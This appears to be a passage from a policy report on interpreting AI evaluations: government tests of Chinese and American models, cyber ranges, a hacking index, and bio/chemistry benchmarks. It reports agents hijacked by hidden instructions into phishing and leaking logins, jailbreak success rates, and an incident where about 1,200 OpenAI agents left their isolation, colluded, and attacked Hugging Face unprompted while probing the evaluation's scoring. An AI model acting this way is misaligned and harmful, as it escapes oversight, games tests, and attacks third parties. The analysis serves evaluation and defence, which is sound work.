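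The largest differences were in security. CAISI tested agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf, for example by answering email. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

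NIST's announcement gives no base rate for the hijacking result. "Twelve times more likely" could mean 12 per cent against 1 per cent, or 60 against 5, a difference that would matter to a company choosing an agent. The jailbreak figures are more informative because they include both rates, though a response counted in them need not contain working instructions.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, concluded from the report that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Most of the debate about red-team results concerns a different kind of danger. An agent that is easy to hijack endangers its users, whereas a model that is worse at hacking is, other things being equal, less useful to an attacker. The report is therefore a fairly good reason to keep DeepSeek's agents off government computers, but it gives little support for treating the models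 as weapons.

CAISI later tested newer Chinese models, and the dispute over one of them shows how much the results depend on who picks the tests. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On a software benchmark that CAISI had built and kept private, the scores were 44 and 60. On difficult hacking challenges they were 32 and 46, though CAISI estimated V4's score from a subset of the tasks.

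CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 did well, but it could still have started with a set that happened to favour American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI likely has a political agenda, and cites an independent index on which the gap between the two countries has stayed roughly constant instead of widening. The index and CAISI's results could differ because they cover different tasks, even if CAISI is unbiased. CAISI also reported that V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, which it would probably have left out if it only wanted to flatter American companies.

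### Whether the comparisons were like for like

In July 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, but downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. It did not use Z.ai's service and warned that results from that service might differ, especially on security and safeguards.

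For the capability evaluations, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their usual external filters, to reduce refusals and measure the models' full ability. It left in place any refusals that developers had trained into the American and Chinese models. One of the tests was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, Opus 4.8 scored 38 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent.

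This is a fair comparison of what the models can do, but the public can download GLM-5.2 and can't get the unfiltered American versions. For an ordinary criminal, the Chinese model may be much closer to the best one available than those scores suggest.

For the safeguard tests, CAISI switched the American models' filters back on and added none to the Chinese models. It reasoned that people would use the American models as public products and GLM-5.2 as a self-hosted copy. Comparing complete products with a bare model is a reasonable way to judge what an attacker could get, but it is poor evidence that Z.ai trained its model carelessly or that customers of Z.ai's own service would get the same answers.

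GLM-5.2 refused most overtly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used a public jailbreak, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which did not sound malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. No public hijacking attack succeeded against it, so the weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek's agents in 2025 does not extend to every Chinese model.

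CAISI seems to have made some effort to be fair to Z.ai. It used the company's recommended prompt on the mathematics tests, where GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. CAISI also reproduced some of Z.ai's results to check its own set-up for errors.

The most recent assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI published it in July 2026 and updated it in August. The American models again ran without their outer filters. The assessment describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

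The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it initial access to the network and directed it to attack. They also listed what the simulation lacked, including active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms, and explained that Moonshot's hosting arrangements had limited which tests they could run. An official can conclude from this that K3 isn't harmless, but not that it can break into any company.

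A joint report on Chinese models published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) goes further than CAISI. It finds that the models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is possible, since a developer could train a model to misbehave only in circumstances that no tester tries. But it also means that no test result could clear a Chinese model. An official who accepts the argument needs other evidence, such as evidence about the developer, and should explain why the same doubt does not apply to American models.

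### Senator Warner's remark about Mythos

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the Pentagon's Cyber Command. Warner was arguing that the government should require tests of leading models before their release.

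After The Economist quoted the remark, people on social media presented it as the NSA confirming a breach. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explained that the remark reportedly concerned an exercise in which the NSA's own red team used Mythos to look for weaknesses in classified networks. The NSA has not said what the team found. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that no government agency had publicly confirmed Warner's claim.

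Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, cautioned against reading the remark literally. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out the caveats. This is a journalist's judgement, not a finding from the exercise, but it is sensible. A red team inside the NSA might begin with working passwords or a map of the network, which a foreign attacker would have to obtain first. "Almost all" could mean four systems out of five or several hundred. "Not in weeks" suggests a comparison with human testers, but Warner gave no figures for them. If the systems had old, well-known flaws, cheaper models might have got in too.

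Still, officials shouldn't ignore the remark. Rudd is in a good position to know, and the claim reflects poorly on his own agency, which helps to protect classified networks. Officials with a security clearance can ask for the red team's report. Others should treat the remark as a good reason to have Mythos tested, but give it less weight than a published result. The administration imposed export controls on Mythos the day after the hearing, but the timing doesn't show that the NSA's exercise was the reason.

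### What each party stands to gain

A developer can have reasons both to play down its models' dangers and to emphasize them. Anthropic loses customers if officials restrict its models, which gives it a reason to play down the dangers. But a reputation for frightening ability also advertises a model to anyone who wants a powerful one, and strict rules may burden smaller competitors more. Government business is another interest. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described technology companies pitching ideas to the administration "to keep federal contracts flowing".

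Contractors have a milder version of the same conflict. A firm that developers hire to look for biological risks may get more work if it finds some, but it also has to keep the developers as clients. Booz Allen Hamilton, which has produced an index of models' hacking ability, sells cyber services to the government.

Evaluators need developers' permission to test unreleased models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses CAISI's new name, calls the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. American companies lend models to CAISI under voluntary agreements, so a company that resented a harsh report could refuse to lend its next model. CAISI faces no such risk with DeepSeek or Z.ai, because it can download their models without asking. It can therefore criticise Chinese developers more freely than American ones,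 even if all its staff are scrupulous.

Governments can also deny one another's evaluators access to models. The June export controls barred foreign nationals from using Mythos, and Straight Arrow reported that the ban covered UK AISI.

The agencies have their own aims. CAISI's tasks, according to NIST, include evaluating American and adversary systems and working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards for the technology. Those tasks are in tension, but this does not show that any particular score is wrong, and CAISI's published methods are a better basis for judging that than its mission statement. Still, an official should give extra weight to results that go against the source's interests, such as CAISI's finding about V4's cost, and look more carefully at results that fully suit those interests.

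### Whether developers' tests displace stricter standards

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and allied safety groups have replaced the established safety standards of defence engineering with weaker tests of their own.

Khlaaf and West contrast AI with the nuclear industry. During the Cold War, elected representatives and regulators, with expert advice, decided how much risk the public should bear. Engineers then had to show that a particular plant met the limit. Khlaaf and West cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. They object that AI developers both measure the risk and decide how much of it is acceptable.

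Khlaaf and West also object to the tests. Safety engineers evaluate a system for a specific use, just as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, and they often set numerical limits on failure. A safety function at the lowest of the four standard levels may fail on 1 to 10 per cent of the occasions when someone needs it, and at the highest level on no more than 0.01 per cent. Developers' general benchmarks have no such limits and are not designed for a specific use. The term "red-teaming" has also changed its meaning. In computer security it meant staging an attack to see whether an organisation would detect it and respond, but AI companies use it for probing a model for harmful outputs. Khlaaf and West fear that officials will hear familiar words and approve military systems with only "a veneer of safety".

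Heron's safeguards failed on 7 per cent of requests, which would put them in the lowest band, and no one would accept that for a reactor's shutdown system. But the bands suit equipment that fails at a fairly steady rate, and an attacker who knows Heron's universal jailbreak can make the safeguards fail almost every time. Officials therefore could not use the nuclear figures without adapting them.

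Khlaaf and West are also mainly concerned with armed forces that rely on AI, for example to help select targets, where the danger is that the model will make mistakes. An official deciding whether to release Heron worries instead that it will work very well for the wrong person. Khlaaf and West regard many claims about dangerous capabilities as speculative. That view has become harder to defend for hacking since they wrote, because Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack by itself in a government test. Their complaint about who sets the limits has held up better, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes a success rate in its published thresholds.

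Developers can reply that hardly anyone else has the access and skill to do the tests. Outsiders can't switch off the filters around Mythos Preview, so CAISI could measure its full ability only with Anthropic's cooperation. Casagrande's team needed the developers' help to test simulated versions of earlier models. If officials refused all evidence that developers helped produce, they would have very little evidence about the most capable closed models.

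That is a good argument for having developers take part in the tests, but not for letting them choose the threshold or decide which results officials see. The argument is also weaker than it used to be, because governments can test open-weight models without permission and are building their own tools. CAISI has private benchmarks for software and hijacking, and Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that NIST will grade models in some areas on data that it keeps exclusive. Developers could supply the model and engineers to help run it, while a government laboratory chooses the tests and publishes the scores.

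### Questions about a result's origin

Selective reporting is especially hard to detect from the result itself. Suppose Heron's maker can choose from five safeguard tests, and an unsafe model has an independent one-in-five chance of passing each by luck. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. An official who sees only a test the model passed will think the evidence much stronger than it is. A critic can likewise make the safeguards look weaker than they are by trying many attacks and reporting only the one that worked.

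An official can ask the following of any result, whether it comes from CAISI, from a contractor's index such as Booz Allen's, or from a chemistry benchmark such as DualChem:

1. Who ran the test, who paid for it, and who could have withdrawn access to the model?
2. Who chose the tasks and the scoring rule, and did they choose before seeing any results?
3. How many other tests or attempts were there, and would officials have heard about them if they had gone the other way?
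4. Which version of the model did the testers use, how did they reach it, and which safeguards were on?
5. Did the comparison models run under the same conditions? If not, does the difference make the gap look larger or smaller?
6. Does a second report rest on separate work, or does it repeat the first through another person?
7. Can somebody with no stake in the answer see the full record and repeat the test?

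## What cyber benchmarks show about attack capability

An official who knows who tested Heron and why still has to find out what the 100 exercises involved. A company could truthfully advertise that its model "completed 62 per cent of hacking tasks" whether the model had done well in an exam or taken over dozens of simulated companies.

### Five kinds of cyber test

| Test | What the model has to do | What the test omits |
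|---|---|---|
| Question set | Answer questions about security, or turn a plain instruction into a computer command | Any actual hacking |
| Capture-the-flag exercise | Break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag" | Linking many steps into one attack |
| Known-flaw test | Write a working attack on a flaw, usually from a description of it | Finding the flaw |
| Simulated network, or "cyber range" | Get from machine to machine until it reaches a goal | Usually, anyone trying to stop it |
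| Real software | Find or exploit flaws in programs that people use | A common scale, since nobody knows how many flaws remain to be found |

AISI began testing models in 2023 by asking them questions in chat, and moved to practical exercises as the models improved. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at these tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

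These exercises are now almost too easy to measure the best models. The six longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite would each take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a computing budget that AISI considers low. A test that two models almost always pass can't show which of them is better. A poor score isn't very reassuring either, because a model that fails these exercises might still be capable of real attacks. Adrian Sanabria, a security practitioner, points out in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that real attacks are much simpler than most capture-the-flag puzzles, because criminals want easy money.

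Tests built on known flaws can have similar names but set very different tasks. CyberGym has 1,507 past flaws, and a model succeeds if it makes the faulty program crash. ExploitGym has 898, and the model has to get its own code to run on the target, which is far more useful to an attacker. But ExploitGym switches off the standard protections, while ExploitBench, the Chrome test on which CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models, leaves them on. The highest possible score also varies. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70 per cent of its flaws allow a full attack, so a model that scored 60 per cent might have done nearly everything possible.

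Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index for *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On that index, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, and Epoch knew of no benchmark that still distinguishes between the best models on finding flaws in source code.

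The cybersecurity company XBOW found Mythos Preview exceptional at finding flaws but less effective at exploiting them, according to Derek Johnson's CyberScoop article *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026). This finding is probably compatible with Epoch's, though the two seem to conflict. XBOW tests attacks on websites, where a model has to interact with a running system, while much of the improvement in Epoch's index came from tests on browsers, operating systems and simulated networks. Officials who are told that a model is "good at exploitation" should therefore ask which kinds of systems it exploited.

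### The Last Ones

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test whether a model can combine these skills in one long attack. The range simulates a company's network, and the attack has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones. The model has to explore the network, steal login details, move between machines and figure out how unfamiliar software works. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the final goal as taking sensitive data from a protected database, while AISI describes it as a full takeover of the network.

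The model starts with access to the network and uses standard hacking tools without human help. It can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours, but gives no human success rate to compare with the models'.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure these rates precisely.

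A doubled completion rate also does not necessarily mean doubled skill. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model with a 96.3 per cent chance of success at each step would complete 30 per cent of its attempts, and one with a 98.4 per cent chance would complete 60 per cent. The average number of steps completed is therefore worth asking for too. It includes progress made in partial attacks, which matter because a human attacker could take over where the model stopped.

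AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The April version of Mythos Preview never finished it. AISI warned against concluding from this that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck on the range's ordinary office systems. The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

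The most recent results from The Last Ones are those in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI.

### What defenders would change

The Last Ones had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended networks, though it judged the model able to attack weakly defended ones. AISI promised ranges with monitoring and live responses to attacks. No title on its blog up to 26 October 2026 mentioned results from such a range.

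Even a mediocre defender could greatly reduce the success rate of a long attack. Suppose a security team has a 3 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps. The attacker's chance of getting through undetected is 0.97³², or 38 per cent, so a model that finishes 60 per cent of undefended attempts would finish about 23 per cent of defended ones. If the team's chance at each step is 10 per cent, the model would finish about 2 per cent.

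The risk to a single company would be low, but a criminal who used the model against 100 such companies would have about an 87 per cent chance of breaking into at least one. The model also had no reason to be quiet on the range. If it were instructed to stay hidden, it might behave differently, and its attack might be slower but harder to catch. The range result is compatible with all these possibilities, so it doesn't show whether the model would beat a real defence. It is much better evidence about organisations that have let their security lapse, because their networks are more like the range.

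### The Booz Allen Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen, a government contractor, says it has tested models against a "live, defended" network, which would fill this gap. It published its first results, covering nine American and nine Chinese models, in *The Offensive Frontier* on 2 September 2026.

Half of a model's index score measures how far it gets through an intrusion. Booz Allen divides the intrusion into seven stages:

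1. Reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target.
2. Initial access to the network.
3. A stable foothold there.
4. Obtaining login details.
5. Gaining higher permissions.
6. Moving to other machines.
7. Taking administrator control of the whole network.

Each model tries this with and without a stolen employee login. The other half tests whether the model can find flaws in compiled software without the source code. It uses a small program with a flaw that Booz Allen planted and a large software library with a real flaw. The index is the simple average of the two halves.

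| Model | Finding flaws | Intrusion | Index | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | Administrator control |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | Administrator control |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | Administrator control |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 | Moving to other machines |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | 36 | Obtaining login details |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | Initial access |
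| Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 9 | 4 | None |

Muse Spark and Kimi K3 both score 38, although Muse Spark took over a network and Kimi K3 did not. The intrusion score is more useful to an official worried about break-ins, and the other score to one worried about new flaws in widely used software. The last column can also mislead, because it records the furthest stage a model reached, not how reliably it got there. Four models took administrator control at least once, but only Mythos did so in every attempt with a stolen login. It was also the only one to succeed without a login.

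The scores for finding flaws are harder to interpret. Booz Allen wrote that both American and Chinese models scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, yet eight of the 18 models scored zero on the flaw-finding half of the index. It also wrote that all nine leading models it tested scored zero on the real flaw, but then wrote that Anthropic's models identified it and Mythos could exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* also points out this contradiction. Officials should put little weight on this half of the index until Booz Allen explains the scores.

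It is also doubtful that the network was actively defended. Booz Allen used intrusion-detection sensors and security logs to check what each model had done, which is a strength because a model can't earn points by falsely claiming success. But in describing its method, Booz Allen doesn't mention any person or software responding to an alarm. Sanabria assumed that nothing in the test tried to stop the models. Booz Allen also reports that its "counter-AI" defences cut attackers' success by more than 95 per cent in its own tests. No one has verified that figure independently, and Booz Allen launched a product of this kind alongside the report. If the figure is even roughly right, Mythos' perfect record with a stolen login suggests that the index network had no such defences.

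Some scores measure a model's willingness to attack as well as its ability. When Booz Allen told models to attack stealthily, OpenAI's general model refused, but a version tuned for cyber work carried out the task. A low intrusion score may therefore mean that a model declined to attack, or that it lacked supporting software. For example, Claude Sonnet rivalled Mythos when Booz Allen gave Sonnet an attack program.

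Booz Allen's original ranking found that only one model in 18 could carry out a complete attack. Within a week of publication, the company replaced it with an addendum in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became the second model to take control reliably, so an official who was still quoting the original finding would have been wrong. By 28 October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models. Claude Opus 5 was first, with administrator control in every attempt, with or without a login. GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that people can run on their own computers, scored 70 for intrusion, compared with a best Chinese score of 47 in the original ranking.

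The scores give some reason to use the word "weapon". The test measures actions instead of answers, and a criminal with administrator control of a network could do enormous damage. Sanabria, who is sceptical of the term, accepts that the test network resembles those of many companies that attackers hit.

Booz Allen's index scores every model, so even Qwen3-Coder, with 4 points, appears on a list of cyber weapons. Half of the score rewards finding flaws, which defenders also have to do. Companies also pay security firms to break into their networks using much the same methods. Sanabria adds that Booz Allen left out the cost of the attacks, which would deter most criminals if it were high enough. The intrusion scores are good evidence that the leading models can take over a network like the one tested without human help. But whether a model is a weapon also depends on who can use it and against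 whom, which Booz Allen did not test.

### Flaws found through Project Glasswing

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their own software. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded. The total was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April, when the project began, and 262 per cent above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that Mythos Preview and other leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw.

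Whoever builds a practice network, or range, plants its weaknesses and may make them easier to find than real ones. The evidence from Firefox avoids this problem because nobody planted the browser's flaws for a model to find.

The increase does not show how much of the work required Mythos Preview. The project came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and people who search harder find more flaws with any tool. Organisation and spending can make a large difference. In an Anthropic experiment that Johnson describes, agents working separately on 15 open-source projects found 21 flaws, while agents that coordinated found 266, using about four times as many tokens.

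Results from curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, suggest that earlier tools were already good. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier AI tools had. But other users found its reports unusually reliable. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This saves time for both defenders and attackers.

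Attributing the extra flaws to Mythos Preview would require giving an older model the same software, budget and staff, and comparing the flaws found with each model. That comparison still would not show whether an attacker could use the flaws to break in, because Glasswing's partners had permission to look for them, and often had the source code and engineers who knew it.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

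During a test of their cyber abilities in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen describes a model that discovered new flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another company's live network. METR, a research non-profit, investigated the episode and published a fuller account in August 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

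In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a network that nobody had designed for them to attack and whose owner had every reason to keep them out. This showed that AI agents can break into more than practice systems, which a test on a cyber range can't show. The attack took place on 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its August 2026 *Incident Technical Report*. The people running a test may therefore fail to notice a real attack in progress.

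But one intrusion does not give a success rate, and people rarely hear about failed attempts elsewhere. A single case also does not show how the agents would do against a bank or a power station with different defences. The number of agents matters too, because a criminal with one subscription might be unable to afford or coordinate hundreds of them. Nobody told these agents to attack Hugging Face, so the episode shows a tendency to go beyond the task as well as an ability to break in, and a model could have either without the other.

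Another incident that month shows why alarms matter. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. The agents had internet access and AISI had switched off the developers' filters, so the public could not easily have reproduced the conditions. AISI's ranges do not penalise agents for actions that would set off such an alarm.

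Evidence about criminals is thinner. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Together, the users had applied AI to every category in a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, from exploring a target to damaging it. But Anthropic chose these accounts because it had detailed information about them, so they may not be typical. Using AI for a task also doesn't mean that it helped. Sanabria wrote in September that he had not seen much evidence of attackers routinely using AI to create attacks on previously unknown flaws. He thinks flaws that are years old still work well enough for them.

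To estimate harm, an official needs to know roughly how many attackers would use the model, how often they would try, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success would do. A cyber range helps estimate only the chance of success, and only for targets similar to the range. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine detailed models that use an AI's benchmark performance to estimate how much it helps attackers. They make their assumptions explicit, which is better than treating a score as a direct measure of harm.

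### Why a score cannot separate attackers from defenders

Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, and writing a working attack is often the best way to prove that a flaw is real. Suppose Heron finds a mistake that lets anyone log in to a hospital's records as a doctor. Heron's score is the same whether the hospital runs it and fixes the mistake or a criminal runs it and steals the records.

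Over two weeks in 2026, AISI staff used leading models defensively, to search for faults in a copy of the institute's own research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

Some test results are more relevant to attack than to defence, or the reverse. An attacker usually has to work without a company's private source code, so performance without the code is especially relevant to misuse. XBOW found that GPT-5.5 without source code beat the older GPT-5 with it, which suggests that keeping code private now offers less protection than it did. The ability to avoid detection also matters more to criminals than to most defenders. Defenders need models that can repair flaws and recognise attacks in progress. Only one of Epoch's roughly fifteen benchmarks explicitly tests defence, by requiring models to turn reports about threats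 into rules for detecting them.

An official who relies on the usual benchmarks will see much more evidence of what attackers could do with a model than of what defenders would lose without it, so restriction may look better than it is. A developer could fairly ask the official to consider evidence such as Glasswing's before withdrawing a model from the people who use it to fix their software.

Safeguards can only partly separate attack from defence. In its October update, Booz Allen reported that every American developer it tested now restricts models from carrying out attacks by themselves, through refusals, screening or special authorisation. But models that refused to attack still helped to find flaws in compiled software. If developers blocked that help too, both criminals and people trying to fix the flaws first would lose it.

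## What biology and chemistry tests show about weapons capability

Testers can build a network and let a model try to take it over, but they cannot run an equivalent test for biological or chemical weapons. An experiment that ended in a working weapon would be illegal in nearly every country and would create the danger it was meant to measure. Testers therefore have to use substitutes, such as exam questions about related science or practical work with harmless materials.

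These substitutes are further from the real event than a cyber range is. The Last Ones had no defenders, but the model carried out the attack itself. Even if a chatbot gives a perfect answer about growing cells, somebody still has to do the work by hand, notice when it is going wrong, and start again. Most disputes about biological evidence are about how much of that work a good answer can replace.

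### Three sets of questions

| Test | What the model has to do | What a correct answer leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Pick one of four answers about background science | Combining the facts into a plan, and all the practical work |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Diagnose problems in virology experiments | Getting materials, spotting the problem, fixing it by hand, producing and releasing an agent |
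| DualChem | Answer chemistry questions that have both harmless and harmful uses | Getting ingredients, carrying out the process safely, making enough, releasing it |

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that cost more than $200,000 to develop. The experts who wrote the questions avoided the most sensitive knowledge and asked about its precursors, neighbours and components. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to put the facts together in the right order.

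A low WMDP score is therefore better evidence that a model lacks weapons capability than a high score is that a model has it. A high score may not even show knowledge of the subject. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, the biology questions are "known to be gameable".

Guessing also inflates the scores. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, it will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 78 per cent corresponds to knowing about 71 per cent of the answers, and a score of 65 per cent to about 53 per cent.

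High scores are also common. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four models that anyone can download, two of them built mainly for programming. The four scored between 78 and 86 per cent on biology and between 65 and 77 per cent on chemistry. If Heron scored 85 per cent on the biology questions, an official could learn nothing about marginal risk from the score, even if its maker's rivals called it alarming, because people can already get the same knowledge from a free model.

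The Virology Capabilities Test is much closer to laboratory work. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote its 322 questions on practical virology. Many are about why an experiment has failed, some include images, and none contain overtly hazardous material. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* cites an average score of only 22.1 per cent for expert virologists who had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities. In April 2026 SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52 per cent and beat every expert who had taken the test.

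A score of 52 here is more impressive than 65 on WMDP because a model has to select all the correct statements from a list. Even with only four statements, it would guess right about 6 per cent of the time. Still, GPT-5.5 got nearly half the questions wrong, and a beginner might waste a month on a bad suggestion that a virologist may recognise. The test also gives the model a competent description of the problem, whereas the user in a real laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and describe it well enough to get a useful answer.

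DualChem, the newest of the three, came out in October 2026. Scale AI developed it with CAISI (now CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives the company's account of the results. Experts selected the benchmark's 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally about 50 per cent accurate. The best reached roughly 67 per cent.

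A Scale researcher told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. Accuracy alone can't show this, because it measures what the model knows, not what a novice can do with it. The other main finding was that models usually answered questions they had recognised as dual-use, and did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. This finding is about access rather than capability. Answering such questions also isn't obviously a fault in every case, since chemistry students and manufacturers routinely ask them.

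Scale keeps the questions private, which makes the scores more trustworthy, but outsiders can't judge whether the questions have much to do with weapons.

Question sets are also especially likely to miss the problem of scale in chemistry. A commenter on the LessWrong post *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* points out that a pathogen can spread by itself, whereas the harm from most chemicals depends on how much somebody produces and releases. A correct answer about making a gram of a chemical is weak evidence that someone could make a tonne. Other things being equal, officials should therefore be slower to infer a risk of mass casualties from a chemistry score than from a biology score.

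Refusals make all these scores harder to interpret. On a related SecureBio test about dangerous pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered, which may have been the easier ones. An official who sees a score "corrected" for refusals should ask how many questions it is based on.

The people behind these tests also overlap a good deal. Scale staff helped write WMDP, as did Kevin Esvelt, who prepared the test tubes for the White House briefing. Agreement between two such benchmarks is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, though the overlap is no reason to distrust any of the results.

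### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial tests whether a model helps people do a task, which a question set can't show because no people take part. Researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups. Both get the same task and ordinary tools such as a search engine, but only one gets the model. The other provides the baseline that GAO's covert test lacked. If the groups are large enough, random assignment will spread talent and experience roughly evenly between them, so the researchers can attribute a big difference in results to the model.

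*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes expressing the result as the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift. In the hacking trial with Heron, 9 of 20 students succeeded with the model and 6 of 20 without it, a ratio of 1.5.

The ratio can mislead when few people succeed. If a model raises the success rate from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, the ratio is 3, but 1,000 attempts would produce only 20 more successes. If it raises the rate from 40 per cent to 60 per cent, the ratio is just 1.5, but the same number of attempts would produce 200 more successes. An official needs the two rates as well as the ratio, and a rough estimate of how many people would try.

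Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the model alone. If it does as well alone as people do with its help, they may be copying its answers, and the trial measures little more than a question set would.

The choice of task matters most. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, advises evaluators to specify which bottleneck the model removes for a given actor. A trial can show a large uplift on a task that was never the bottleneck. For example, a model might halve the time it takes to write a plan when the hard part is carrying it out.

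### The 2024 trials by RAND and OpenAI

The RAND Corporation and OpenAI published the first prominent trials in 2024. Both tested work on paper.

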